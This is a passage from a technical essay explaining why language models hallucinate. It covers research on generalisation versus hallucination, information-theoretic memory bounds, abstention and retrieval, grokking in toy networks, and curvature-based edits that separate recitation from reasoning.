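The Frobenius norm is √3, or about 1.73, when x is 0 and 2 when x is 1, so a preference for a small Frobenius norm leaves the entry at 0. The singular values are about 1.62 and 0.62 when x is 0, which gives a nuclear norm of about 2.24. When x is 1, they are 2 and 0, which gives a nuclear norm of 2, the lowest value for any x. A preference for a small nuclear norm therefore sets the entry to 1. The two rows are then identical, so the network can describe both people with one pattern.

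Huang and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the correct implication for an untrained person beats every other answer by at least the smaller of 1 and

√(people trained with both ÷ people trained with the fact only)

The required margin on the training data is 1. With four people of the first kind and sixteen of the second, as in the experiment on large models, the bound is 0.5. One example is enough to give a positive margin. The bound depends only on the number of people of each kind, so it is the same whether the second column is French or Java.

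The proof covers a single layer with simplified attention, and for separate matrices it assumes fixed attention weights. Inference is less reliable in deep networks. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) describes models that can repeat a fact from fine-tuning but can't reason with it. Its explanation is that training often stores the fact in very early or late layers, while multi-step reasoning takes place in the middle layers. Moving the stored information into the middle layers restored much of the missing reasoning ability.

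Out-of-context reasoning may not be a single mechanism either. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied a model that was fine-tuned to choose the safe option in various scenarios and then described itself as cautious. They found that fine-tuning had essentially added one constant vector to its activity, which pushed it towards caution in general. This differs from linking each of five cities to its own language.

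### Filling in a table

Wong (2025), in *'Generalization is hallucination' through the lens of tensor completions*, gives a more general account of how filling in gaps can lead to both kinds of answer. Imagine a table with one row for each possible first word, one column for each possible second word, and a third word in each cell. A table with three or more dimensions is a tensor, and a language model fills in every cell, including those for word pairs it has never seen. Suppose the training text contains only "mouse eats cheese" and "mice eat cheese":

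| First word | "eats" | "eat" |
|---|---|---|
| mouse | cheese | cheese (filled in) |
| mice | cheese (filled in) | cheese |

No training text begins "mouse eat", so the loss doesn't depend on what the model predicts there. The simplest table that fits the training text has "cheese" in all four cells, because its two rows are then the same. Someone who mistypes the verb would probably be happy with that prediction. But the same structure can also produce false claims. Suppose the training text is "Jack Jill siblings" and "Jane John siblings":

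| First name | "Jill" | "John" |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | siblings | siblings (filled in) |
| Jane | siblings (filled in) | siblings |

If Jack is John's father, the model has invented a family relationship. Wong calls the filled-in sequences artifacts and counts them in trained toy transformers. Across 400 random datasets, one small network assigned a probability of at least 0.95 to many new sequences, 5 to 20 times the number it had seen in training. Networks with fewer weights produced more artifacts, so limited storage contributes to the problem, but larger networks also produced many.

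Wong concludes that whether an artifact is a generalisation or a hallucination is "subjective". The distinction is relational rather than subjective, but the tables show that the network can't separate the two using this training text alone. More text could help, such as a statement that Jack and John are friends. Wong also suggests training a network to produce a special "unsupported" token for some word pairs absent from the text, though this could suppress useful predictions too.

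### Associations in models trained on ordinary text

The same pattern appears in larger models, in tests that use no invented people. Peng, An and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Correlation in LM's Compositional Generalization and Hallucination*, compared a model's scores for completions of "X lives in the city of" with its scores for completions of "X lives in the country of". One linear formula, a matrix multiplication plus a constant, predicted the country scores well from the city scores across thousands of words substituted for X.

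The matrix linked Shanghai most strongly to China and Indianapolis most strongly to India. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to place someone in a new city, the model also moved that person to the right country 54% of the time, compared with about 1% by chance. But when the new city was Indianapolis, the model tended to put the person in India. This is a clearer hallucination than "Raul codes in Java", because Indianapolis is in the United States regardless of the training text.

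The formula didn't account for every error. It linked Helsinki strongly to Finland, but the model answered "Sweden" because the model already gave Sweden a much higher probability. A strong correlation also doesn't guarantee useful inferences. The scores for "X+1=" predicted those for "X+2=" very well, but mostly by repeating the same number, so learning one answer never produced the right answer to the other.

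Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Chameleons*, studied errors caused by irrelevant text in the prompt. Llama-3 answered "French" when asked for the original language of the film *A Secret*, but "Japanese" when a sentence about the Honda Civic came before the question. The researchers call this error class-based misgeneralisation. The model combines the right type of answer, a language, with a country taken from the irrelevant sentence.

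Across 39 kinds of factual question, adding an irrelevant sentence reduced Llama-3's accuracy only from 47.2% to 43.1%, but it changed 38.3% of the answers. In a sample of 500 candidate answers introduced by the extra sentences across the three models tested, 71% both belonged to the right class and used a recognisable feature of the irrelevant sentence. These errors are therefore far from random, and the method behind them sometimes gives a correct answer by luck.

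In Llama-3, scores for words such as "languages" rose in earlier layers than scores for particular languages. The researchers found two competing pathways, one carrying information from the question and the other from the irrelevant sentence, and both were active whichever answer the model gave. Blocking attention to the irrelevant sentence at two layers changed 465 of 1,000 answers based on that sentence to answers based on the question. Blocking attention to the question changed 225 of 1,000 answers in the other direction.

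This experiment partly supports a shared mechanism, since the model combines a class with a feature in both cases. But it shows that different pathways can supply the feature, and that an intervention can favour one of them. The pathways don't correspond to truth and falsehood, because the model often answers wrongly from the question alone.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument about how models follow rules in the prompt and fail to respect evidence in it. It proposes that a model can represent the role a piece of text plays without that information controlling its answer. The information has much effect only if its contributions to the output are large enough and mostly in the same direction.

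### Patterns that are usually right

Some misleading associations are useful most of the time. A surname ending in "-kov" is good evidence of a Russian birthplace, but some people with such names were born elsewhere. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained models on synthetic biographies and varied how often the surname determined other details. The stronger the link, the less often models said "I don't know" about people they had never encountered, even after being trained to say it. Increasing the models' size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters didn't solve the problem.

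They also analysed kernel regression, a simpler kind of learning that approximates very wide neural networks. In their model, some cases follow a pattern 99% of the time, and the other cases have random labels. They proved that, under certain conditions and with enough data, a learner that fits every training example and still generalises well will be confident about new cases that seem to fit the pattern, including the 1% that break it. A learner that stores each example separately avoids these confident errors but hardly generalises.

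In the same analysis, the learner's confidence is close to zero for new cases in the random group. Asking a model for Odile Varnham's birthday is closer to this case. A model can infer a false birthplace from a pattern in surnames, but no pattern in the training text points to March 14. Generalisation may explain why the model answers with a date instead of a city, but not why it gives that particular date so confidently. Some researchers call false answers that draw on real associations with the subject "associated hallucinations", to distinguish them from guesses of this kind.

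### The open-world argument

Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, argues that some false generalisation is unavoidable for any learner:

1. A model has finite training data, but people can ask it about new tasks and future situations without limit.
2. Many different rules fit the same training data and disagree about new cases.
3. The data can't guarantee which of these rules will hold in future.
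4. A useful model has to answer at least some new questions.
5. Some of its answers will therefore be wrong.

In Bertrand Russell's classic illustration, a farmer feeds a turkey at the same time every day, so it expects to be fed the next day too. It is right until the day the farmer kills it. Xu contrasts errors like this with false memorisation, where the output contradicts a fact in the training data. Developers can in principle correct false memorisation, because the training data are finite. Xu doesn't count outdated facts as hallucinations.

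Suzuki and colleagues have proved that enough good data and suitable algorithms can make the probability of hallucination arbitrarily small. Xu accepts that errors can become rare when new questions resemble the training data, but denies that this condition holds in an open world. The two results are compatible because errors can be unavoidable yet rare.

Xu also argues that abstention can't completely solve the problem. If a model learned that 1+1=2 and that x*2=x+x, we would want it to work out 1*2, not reply that it doesn't know. This is a good objection to abstaining on every unfamiliar question, but a model could answer the multiplication and decline to give Varnham's birthday. Deciding when to abstain also requires generalisation, so the model would still make mistakes, though perhaps far fewer. It could also express doubt, which would make a wrong answer tentative rather than a confident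 false statement.

The argument applies to people and turkeys as well as to language models. It gives a good reason to expect errors from anything that learns from limited experience, but it can't show that two learners use the same mechanism, or that one learner uses the same mechanism for two different answers.

### How far the shared mechanism extends

Association explains false answers that follow a misleading pattern. It doesn't explain errors such as copying a wrong date from a biography, repeating old text about Pluto, or getting a sum wrong because the sampler drew an unlikely token. It also doesn't explain the reasoning errors in *When Do Hallucinations Arise?*, where memorised paths can override the prompt.

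Fine-tuning can also cause errors on facts that a model previously got right. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained models on a mixture of familiar and new facts. As the models learned the new facts, their accuracy on other facts they had previously got right fell by about 15 percentage points. It stayed stable when the training contained only familiar facts.

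To find the cause, the researchers taught a model which countries made-up places were in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others random codes. After a million new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with the realistic names but by no more than 4 with the codes. This is probably because the network represents Bergadena much as it represents Milan, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece. Like Huang and colleagues' result, this depends on overlapping representations, but here the model loses a fact it had stored, while the model in the Raul example draws a new conclusion.

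The case for a shared mechanism therefore supports part of the one-process view. When one association produces both true and false answers, "generalisation" and "hallucination" describe the outcomes, and there may be no separate mechanism for each. The evidence for this comes from learned weights and associations, not from the shared sampling loop. Huang and colleagues trained two small networks on the same task, with the same loss and training data. Both could represent the same functions, but one could only repeat what it had learned, while the other also made inferences.

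Wong warns that equating generalisation with hallucination is "vacuously true" if both words just mean predictions outside the training set. Huang and colleagues' claim is more substantial because it could have been false, if a network had used separate components for real and arbitrary links. In their small network, the same matrices would handle both. In the five large models, however, they measured only the ranking of answers and didn't switch off any components, so they can't rule out that these models use associations from pretraining for French and from fine-tuning for Java.

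## Why limited memory sets recall and rule learning against accuracy

Learned associations don't explain false answers about arbitrary facts, such as Odile Varnham's birthday. Three mathematical results from 2026 address such facts. One traces false answers to facts missing from the training data. The other two show that a model can give false answers even about facts it has seen, if it has too little memory to store them all.

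### Generating valid text and recognising it

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that generating valid text is at least as hard as judging whether a text is valid. They divide plausible texts into a set V of valid texts, which includes "I don't know", and a set E of errors. They assume that all the training text is valid.

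They then set a yes-or-no test called Is-It-Valid. Half of the items are valid texts drawn from the training distribution, and the other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test, because its probabilities can act as a classifier. If |E| is the number of possible errors, the classifier answers "valid" whenever the model gives a text a probability above 1/|E|. The theorem relates the two tasks:

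err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv is the share of the test that it gets wrong. The term |V|/|E| is small when there are far more wrong responses than valid ones. A birthday question has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so the term is about 0.005. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the probability the model gives to all texts above the threshold and the probability the training distribution gives them.

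The proof looks at the two mistakes the classifier can make:

- It may accept an error. The model then generates that error with a probability above 1/|E|, while the error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test. The model therefore generates such errors at least twice as often as they appear on the test.
- It may reject a valid text. All the valid texts below the threshold together get at most |V|/|E| of the model's probability. If they are common in the training text, a calibrated model has to give a similar amount of probability to texts below the threshold, and most of it must then go to errors.

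A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but if the training text is full of answers, its δ is large. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because whenever δ isn't zero, multiplying the probabilities of all texts above the threshold by some factor would lower the loss.

As Kalai and colleagues wrote in the 2025 version of the paper, the proof covers any method of fitting a probability distribution to text, not just next-token prediction, and it is no more significant that a model produces one word at a time than that people do. This counts against the version of the one-process view that blames hallucination on the sampling loop, because a calibrated model that produced whole pages at once would be subject to the same bound.

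### Facts that appear once

On the Is-It-Valid test, no model can do better than chance on birthdays that are missing from its training data. To estimate how many are missing, Kalai and colleagues use a method devised by Alan Turing. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday appears nowhere else. By this method, the next such statement has an estimated 20% chance of being about someone new. Similarly, a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once can expect to see more new ones.

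The singleton rate, sr, is the share of training examples that answer a question answered nowhere else in the data. For arbitrary facts, with N training examples and at least |E_c| wrong answers to each question, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Kalai and colleagues say that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, pretrained models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. With a billion examples, the exact bound for a calibrated model is 19%, because the two middle terms subtract about half a percentage point each. With a million examples the bound falls to about 8%, and with 10,000 it is below zero and gives no information.

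The model's errors may all be about people whose birthdays it never read, rather than people whose birthdays appear once. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated learner that remembers every answer it has seen, including the one-off birthdays, and guesses at random about everyone else. Its error rate is still almost exactly the singleton rate, because the share of one-off birthdays indicates how often people whose birthdays it never read will come up.

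The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* proves the lower bound by treating answers missing from the training data as if they were picked at random after training. This is valid because training can't depend on answers that aren't in the data. No classifier can then beat chance on a missing date, because the date is picked only after the classifier has been trained.

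Country capitals appear many times in any large corpus, so their singleton rate is zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Most books and articles are also mentioned repeatedly, but models have often invented references. The theorem allows for this because it gives only a minimum error rate, but the errors need another explanation. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model may represent such facts poorly.

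Their simplest example of a poor model is a trigram model, an older type that predicts each word from the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence with "He", it uses only "out of", so it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". If both prompts are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on. So even within this one theory, false answers have more than one cause.

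### A filter that never forgets

Kalai and colleagues' ideal learner has unlimited memory and errs because it lacks data. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) study the reverse case. They assume that the model sees every fact during training and that every other plausible claim is false. With enough memory, the model could avoid all errors by accepting the claims it has seen and rejecting the rest. They ask what it should do with less memory.

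Computer scientists call this problem membership testing, and have used a device called a Bloom filter for it since 1970. A website might use one to check whether a username is taken:

1. The filter starts as a row of zeros.
2. For each taken name, a fixed formula picks several positions in the row, and the filter changes them to ones.
3. To check a name, the filter applies the same formula and answers "taken" if all of that name's positions hold ones.

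A taken name always passes this check. A free name usually fails, but occasionally other names have filled all its positions, and the filter wrongly classifies it as taken. A smaller filter produces more of these false positives, but every taken name still passes.

A filter that never forgets needs at least log₂(1/β) bits for each stored item, where β is its false-positive rate. A rate of 1 in 1,000 therefore costs about 10 bits per name, however long the names are. Guo and Li extend this result to systems that give a confidence score between 0 and 1, as a language model can. They prove that when facts are very rare among plausible claims, the least memory needed per fact is

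KL(μ_K ‖ μ_N) = Σ μ_K(x) log₂(μ_K(x)/μ_N(x))

where μ_K(x) is the share of facts that get the score x and μ_N(x) is the share of non-facts that do. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if facts and non-facts get the same scores and grows as their scores become easier to tell apart. To find the best use of memory, Guo and Li minimise it over all scoring schemes that keep the average error within chosen limits.

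Under a logarithmic loss like the one used in pretraining, exactly one scheme is best. It gives every fact the same high score and most non-facts a score of zero, but it gives the remaining share of non-facts, q, the same high score as the facts. This takes log₂(1/q) bits of memory per fact, so each extra bit per fact halves the share of non-facts that the model accepts.

One of Guo and Li's experiments shows why forgetting some facts isn't better than accepting some false claims. The "facts" were 15,145 random strings of 15 letters, out of about 1.7 × 10²¹ possible strings. Storing the list exactly would take about 58 bits per string. With only 2 bits per string, a model that stored strings exactly could keep about 3% of them. A model that worked like a filter could recognise all of them with the same memory, but would also accept a quarter of all other strings. Ruling out every false claim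 takes a lot of memory when there are so many.

The ideal model also cannot remove its hallucinations by rejecting claims below some confidence level. The false claims it accepts have the same confidence score as the facts, so any cut-off that rejects those claims also rejects the facts.

Guo and Li trained small transformers, with about 9,000 to 33,000 parameters, to tell the 15,145 strings from others. Most false strings scored near zero, but some scored as high as the true ones. When they gave more weight to recognising true strings, the networks did so more reliably but also accepted many more false ones. A network with one parameter per string used about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for its error rates. They also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, an open language model, on 10,000 random 13-digit numbers or 10,000 real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. In both cases it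 was 14% to 22% above the minimum. Pretraining helped it learn faster but didn't noticeably improve the final trade-off.

This is good evidence that real networks can behave like the theoretical filter. But the researchers trained the networks on labelled false claims, which ordinary pretraining doesn't provide, and asked them to judge claims rather than write text.

The theory also matters only if memory is scarce, and it may be scarce even in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. If Llama 3.1 405B stored 3.6 bits per parameter, as the small models trained on random strings did, it would hold about 1.5 trillion bits, or 0.1 bits for each token of its training text. This is only a rough comparison, because ordinary text is far more compressible than random strings. Guo and Li also cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues, who trained models on 400,000 invented profiles. Their largest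 model, with about 253 million parameters, was right only about 40% of the time about people who appeared four times in training. A model with 7.2 million parameters wrote fluently but got almost all of them wrong.

### How many wrong birthdays?

Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, turn the same idea into a bound that is easy to apply. They measure information in nats, which are like bits but use natural logarithms, so that one nat is about 1.44 bits. Suppose a model's confidence scores carry at most R nats per fact about which claims are true. If the model accepts a share α of the facts, its false-positive rate β satisfies

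β ≥ exp(−(R + h(α))/α), where h(α) = −α ln α − (1 − α) ln(1 − α)

For a model that accepts every fact, α is 1, h(α) is 0, and the bound is simply β ≥ e⁻ᴿ.

A counting argument explains the simple version. Suppose a model accepts L of N plausible claims, including all the true ones. Knowing which claims it accepts narrows the search for each fact from N claims to L, so the model must store at least ln(N/L) nats per fact. If it can store only R nats per fact, it must accept at least a fraction e⁻ᴿ of the plausible claims.

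For birthdays, each person has 364 wrong dates. With 5 nats per fact, e⁻⁵ is about 0.0067, so a model that accepts every true birthday also accepts about 2.5 wrong dates per person. The table gives the minimum number of wrong dates for other amounts of memory, and for models that accept only some of the true birthdays:

| Memory per fact | All true birthdays accepted | 90% accepted | 50% accepted |
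|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nats | 18.1 | 9.0 | 0.2 |
| 4 nats | 6.7 | 3.0 | 0.03 |
| 5 nats | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.004 |

These figures assume that true claims are vanishingly rare, much rarer than one date in 365. A more exact version of the bound, from the proofs in Xu and colleagues' paper, leaves about 1.5 wrong dates per person at 5 nats, because the 2.5 accepted dates then include the right one.

Birthdays are a fairly easy case, since 5.9 nats (8.5 bits) are enough to store a date exactly. With 5 nats per person, a model could store 84 birthdays in every 100 exactly and abstain on the others. It would need a way to identify whose birthdays it had stored that takes little memory, such as keeping only the first 84% in alphabetical order. Forgetting is therefore a reasonable strategy for birthdays, although it is a very poor one for 15-letter strings. Whether hallucinating uses memory better than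 forgetting depends on how many plausible alternatives each fact has.

### Unwanted generalisation

Xu and colleagues describe hallucination about random facts as an "unwanted generalization" of confidence from facts to non-facts. They show that generalisation and hallucination both involve the mutual information I(U; T), where U records whether a randomly chosen example was in the training set and T is some output of the model about that example. I(U; T) measures how much T reveals about U.

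If T is the model's loss on the example, a low value is good. It means that the model does about as well on new examples as on old ones, so the generalisation gap is small:

|gap| ≤ √(I / (2ρ(1 − ρ)))

Here I is the average information that an example's loss gives about whether the example was in the training set, and ρ is the share of examples that were in it. If ρ is 0.5 and I is 0.005 nats, the gap is at most 10 percentage points.

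Suppose T is the model's confidence in a claim, and the training set contains all the true claims and no others. A low value is then bad, because the model is nearly as confident in false claims as in true ones. So failing to distinguish training data from other data can be called hallucination in this case and generalisation in the other.

This gives the one-process view some support, but the resemblance is abstract. A model infers that Raul codes in Java because it has learned a link between Paris and Java. It accepts wrong dates for Varnham's birthday because its memory is too coarse to exclude them, not because it has learned a link between those dates and the true one.

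### Three uses of memory

Most knowledge isn't a list of random facts, so Xu and colleagues also study a world with rules. Its atomic facts are ones that no rule implies, such as that Alice's father is Bob and that Bob's mother is Carol. Rules combine them into composite facts, such as that Carol is Alice's grandmother. The training set S contains some of the true facts, and K records which ones. Let W be the trained model, Θ the rules, B the atomic facts and Z the full collection of true facts. The information that the model holds about its training set then splits exactly into three parts:

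I(W; S) = I(W; Θ) + I(W; B | Θ) + I(W; K | Z)

- **Rule learning**, I(W; Θ), is what the model has learned about the rules.
- **Atomic-fact memory**, I(W; B | Θ), is what it has learned about the atomic facts, beyond what the rules reveal.
- **Excess memorisation**, I(W; K | Z), is what it reveals about which true facts happened to be in its training set.

For example, a model may infer that Carol is Alice's grandmother by combining two atomic facts with a rule. If seeing that sentence in training also raises the model's confidence in it, the increase contributes to excess memorisation. Most of the measures of memorisation described earlier would count a stored birthday as memorised, but this narrower definition assigns it to atomic-fact memory.

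If the model can hold at most C nats about its training set, the three parts have to share them. For a model that accepts all n₁ atomic facts, again assuming that true claims are very rare,

β ≥ exp(−(C − C_rule − C_gen)/n₁)

where C_rule is the least information needed to recover the rules with a given reliability, and C_gen is the least excess memorisation that the model's generalisation gap implies. Suppose a model has 6,000 nats for 1,000 birthdays and some rules, with no generalisation gap. If the rules take 1,000 nats, 5 are left for each birthday, which means at least 2.5 wrong dates per person. If the rules take 2,000 nats, 4 are left, and the minimum rises to 6.7.

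The bound sets a much lower minimum on the memory needed for a generalisation gap. If a model trained on half of 20,000 composite facts has a gap of 10 percentage points, it must have used at least 50 nats for excess memorisation, though it may have used far more.

Learning rules can save memory. A model that has learned that a parent's mother is a grandmother doesn't have to store each person's grandmother separately. Rules compete for memory only with facts that no rule implies, and Guo and Li argue that the rules usually take priority. A grammatical rule helps predict millions of sentences, so learning it reduces the training loss much more than learning one organist's birthday does.

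### Varying the rules and the training mixture

Xu and colleagues tested these trade-offs on small transformers with 0.66 million to 18.4 million parameters. They trained the models on three-token facts, each made up of an entity, a relation and another entity. The training data included all the atomic facts (24,704 in the main experiments) and some of the composite facts that followed from them. The researchers counted a false version of an atomic fact as a hallucination if the model gave it a probability at least as high as the lowest it gave to any true fact.

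In one experiment, the researchers kept the atomic facts and 4,096 rules fixed and varied the share of composite facts in the training data from 25% to 95%. Small and medium-sized models generally made the fewest errors with an intermediate share, while larger models were less sensitive to the mixture. In another experiment, they kept the number of training facts the same but increased the number of rules from 16 to 256 and then 6,400. Among models of the same size, more rules led to more false positives, but this problem was again smaller in larger models.

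These results fit the theory, but they don't show that rules pushed atomic facts out of memory. The cut-off depends on the lowest-scoring true fact, which may be a composite fact that was not in the training data. If a model failed to infer one such fact, the cut-off would fall, and more false atomic facts would pass even if the model's memory of atomic facts hadn't changed. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments give qualitative evidence and don't measure the three parts directly.

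They also analyse a deliberately crude model to show why the mixture of atomic and composite facts in the training data matters. The model learns only one number, the centre of a bell curve, and accepts any claim close enough to that centre. Atomic facts cluster in one place and composite facts in another. Adding composite facts to the training data moves the centre towards them, so the model recognises more composite facts and fewer atomic ones. It can cover both clusters by accepting claims farther from the centre, but then it also accepts more false ones. The best mixture reduces this trade-off but can't remove it.

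### Amounts of information and parts of a network

As in the rules-and-facts model of Farné and colleagues, a single training objective covers everything the model learns, which agrees with the one-process view about training. But the three quantities in the decomposition are defined separately and can change separately. For example, a researcher can add rules without changing the number of atomic facts, or enlarge the model without changing the data. In this theory, "memorisation" and "generalisation" therefore refer to different things.

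Hallucination happens when a model accepts most of the facts but has too little atomic-fact memory to exclude the false alternatives. It isn't one of the three quantities, and the theory needs no separate process to produce false claims, so in this respect it is closer to the one-process view. The theory also divides memorisation into two parts. More atomic-fact memory allows a model to make fewer false claims, while excess memorisation takes up space without helping.

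The theory doesn't show where a network stores information about rules and facts. Mutual information describes the weights as a whole, averaged over the worlds and training sets that might have occurred. A network could hold 1,000 nats about rules and 5,000 about birthdays in the same weights or in different layers, and the equation would be the same. Researchers have to intervene on the network to find out how the two are stored.

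*The Cost of Compression* (2026) uses the word "mechanism" in this more abstract sense. Its bound combines errors about facts in the training data with guesses about facts missing from it, and the paper calls compression "a separable mechanism" but not a complete theory of hallucination. The two sources of error have different remedies. A larger model may retain Varnham's birthday from a single newsletter when a small model fails to. But if no document mentions the birthday, a larger model trained on the same text still won't have learned it.

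### Abstaining and looking things up

The bounds rest on strong assumptions. Real facts are rarely completely random, few models accept every true fact, and there are sometimes only a few plausible alternatives. The bounds also give only the minimum information a task requires. Xu and colleagues note that this minimum doesn't determine how training divides up a model's capacity or whether any model can reach it.

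Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only in base models. They point out that a program would never hallucinate if it used a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program is badly calibrated in the theorem's sense, so it doesn't contradict the theorem. Post-training can likewise make a language model hallucinate less and become less calibrated in that sense, because the model no longer has to match the frequencies in the training text.

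A model can avoid all the errors implied by the singleton bound by abstaining, but only if it can distinguish questions it has seen answered from those it hasn't. This is a membership test, and by the filter formula, wrongly recognising no more than 1 in 1,000 unfamiliar people takes about 10 bits of memory for each familiar person, more than the 8.5 bits needed to store a birthday. Guo and Li already count rejecting a claim as abstention, so in their setting a stricter cut-off reduces false claims only by also rejecting more facts.

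That exchange can still be worthwhile. In the birthday table, accepting 90% of true birthdays instead of all of them cuts the minimum number of wrong dates by at least half. Kalai and colleagues cite a test of factual questions in which OpenAI's o4-mini abstained on 1% and got 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% and got 26% wrong. The more cautious model still answered 22% correctly, compared with 24% for o4-mini. These are different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of abstaining in either one, but it shows that a model can avoid many false answers without losing many correct ones.

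Retrieval avoids the memory limit more directly. An assistant that can look up birthdays doesn't need to store them in its weights. Guo and Li give this as a reason why retrieval reduces hallucination, as do Xu and colleagues. The assistant still has to abstain when its search finds nothing.

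## Whether reciting, recalling facts and reasoning use separable parts of a network

Researchers test whether a network keeps its rules and its stored facts in different places by damaging parts of it and seeing what it can still do. The clearest results come from toy networks that learn only one kind of sum. Results from full language models are more mixed. An edit published in October 2025 almost stopped one model from reciting its training text and left its logical reasoning intact, but also damaged its arithmetic.

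### Two ways to get the same sums right

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, reported that small networks can start to solve new problems long after they have memorised the training examples, a delayed improvement they called grokking. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside such a network. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 100 + 50 makes 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on those rose to nearly 100%.

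The final network doesn't carry digits. It treats numbers as angles and adds them by rotation:

1. It represents each number a by the sine and cosine of 2πka/113, for five different values of k.
2. Its attention and feed-forward layers combine these to get the sine and cosine for a + b.
3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
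4. It adds up the results for the five values of k, and the answer with the highest total wins.

One value of k isn't enough, because some wrong answers score nearly as well as the right one. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. With k = 35, the same answer scores −0.99, so its total across values of k is well below the right answer's.

To check this account, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five waves increased the loss substantially. Keeping only the five waves reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output had been making the predictions worse.

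They then made similar cuts in snapshots from earlier in training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs and didn't use the five waves. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes it relied on them increasingly, but did no better on new pairs. Its accuracy on new pairs jumped only between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, as the memorised answers faded. The cause was probably weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all the weights slightly at each training step. Without it or something similar, these networks didn't grok. Varma and colleagues' explanation, as summarised in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), is that the circuit for the rule produces higher logits than the memorising circuit from weights of the same total size, so weight decay favours the rule.

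The training objective and the network's answers to the training pairs stayed the same throughout, but the network produced those answers from memory after 1,400 passes and calculated them after 14,000. One objective can therefore produce two mechanisms with identical outputs, so those outputs don't show which mechanism the network is using.

By the end of training, though, the memorised answers had mostly gone. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, kept both mechanisms in one network by including training answers that broke the rule. The network had 500 hidden neurons and was trained on addition modulo 97, with 35% of the training answers replaced by random ones. Without weight decay, it learned to return the random answers and still got nearly all new pairs of numbers right.

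Some of its neurons had the regular wave pattern that rotation requires, and others didn't. When the researchers deleted neurons one at a time, starting with the least regular, the network lost the random answers but could still add. When they started with the most regular, it lost the ability to add but kept the random answers. This is a double dissociation, because each ability could be lost without the other. The researchers also had an exact formula for how the regular neurons add, which is evidence that adding and recall used different methods as well as different components. But this network isn't a language model, and it learned only one kind of sum.

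### Directions that few examples use

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for a similar division in OLMo 2 7B, an open language model with about 7 billion weights. Instead of neurons they studied directions, which are ways of changing many weights at once in fixed proportions. If a small step in some direction makes the loss rise steeply, the loss has high curvature in that direction. If the loss hardly changes, the direction is flat. Near a minimum of the loss, a step of size ε in direction v has this effect:

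rise in loss ≈ ½ ε² vᵀHv

H, the Hessian, is the table of the loss's second derivatives, and vᵀHv is the curvature in direction v.

Earlier researchers had found that the loss on a single memorised example is sharply curved. Merullo and colleagues realised that the directions used for memorisation are relatively flat when averaged over many examples, because each memorised example is sensitive to different directions in the model's weights. Suppose a model has trained on 1,000 passages. One direction has a curvature of 100 for a memorised poem and 0 for the other 999 passages, so its average is 0.1. Another direction helps with grammar and has a curvature of 1 for every passage, so its average is 1. The poem's direction is ten times flatter on average, even though reciting the poem depends heavily on it.

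The full Hessian of a model this size is far too large to compute, so the researchers approximated it for one table of weights at a time. Using about 20 million tokens of text, they recorded the inputs to each table and how sensitive the loss was to its outputs. This gave them a set of input directions vⱼ with strengths μⱼ and a set of output directions uᵢ with strengths λᵢ. The curvature for a pair of directions is roughly λᵢμⱼ. They then edited each table W as follows:

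1. Write the table as a sum over all pairs, W = Σ Cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ.
2. Rank the pairs from the highest curvature to the lowest.
3. Keep pairs from the top of the list until they account for 60% of the total curvature.
4. Set Cᵢⱼ to zero for all the others.

The researchers edited two of the three weight matrices in the feed-forward layers of three late blocks. The edit doesn't require a list of memorised passages, though they used some memorised passages to choose which blocks to edit and how much to remove.

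Before the edit, the model could continue 99.9% of a set of memorised passages exactly for 48 tokens. Afterwards it could do so for 3.4%. On famous quotations, which the researchers hadn't used to tune the edit, exact recitation fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. The other abilities they tested suffered much less:

| Ability | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Open-book questions, with a source in the prompt | 93–99% |
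| Closed-book questions, answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Recitation | 3–16% |

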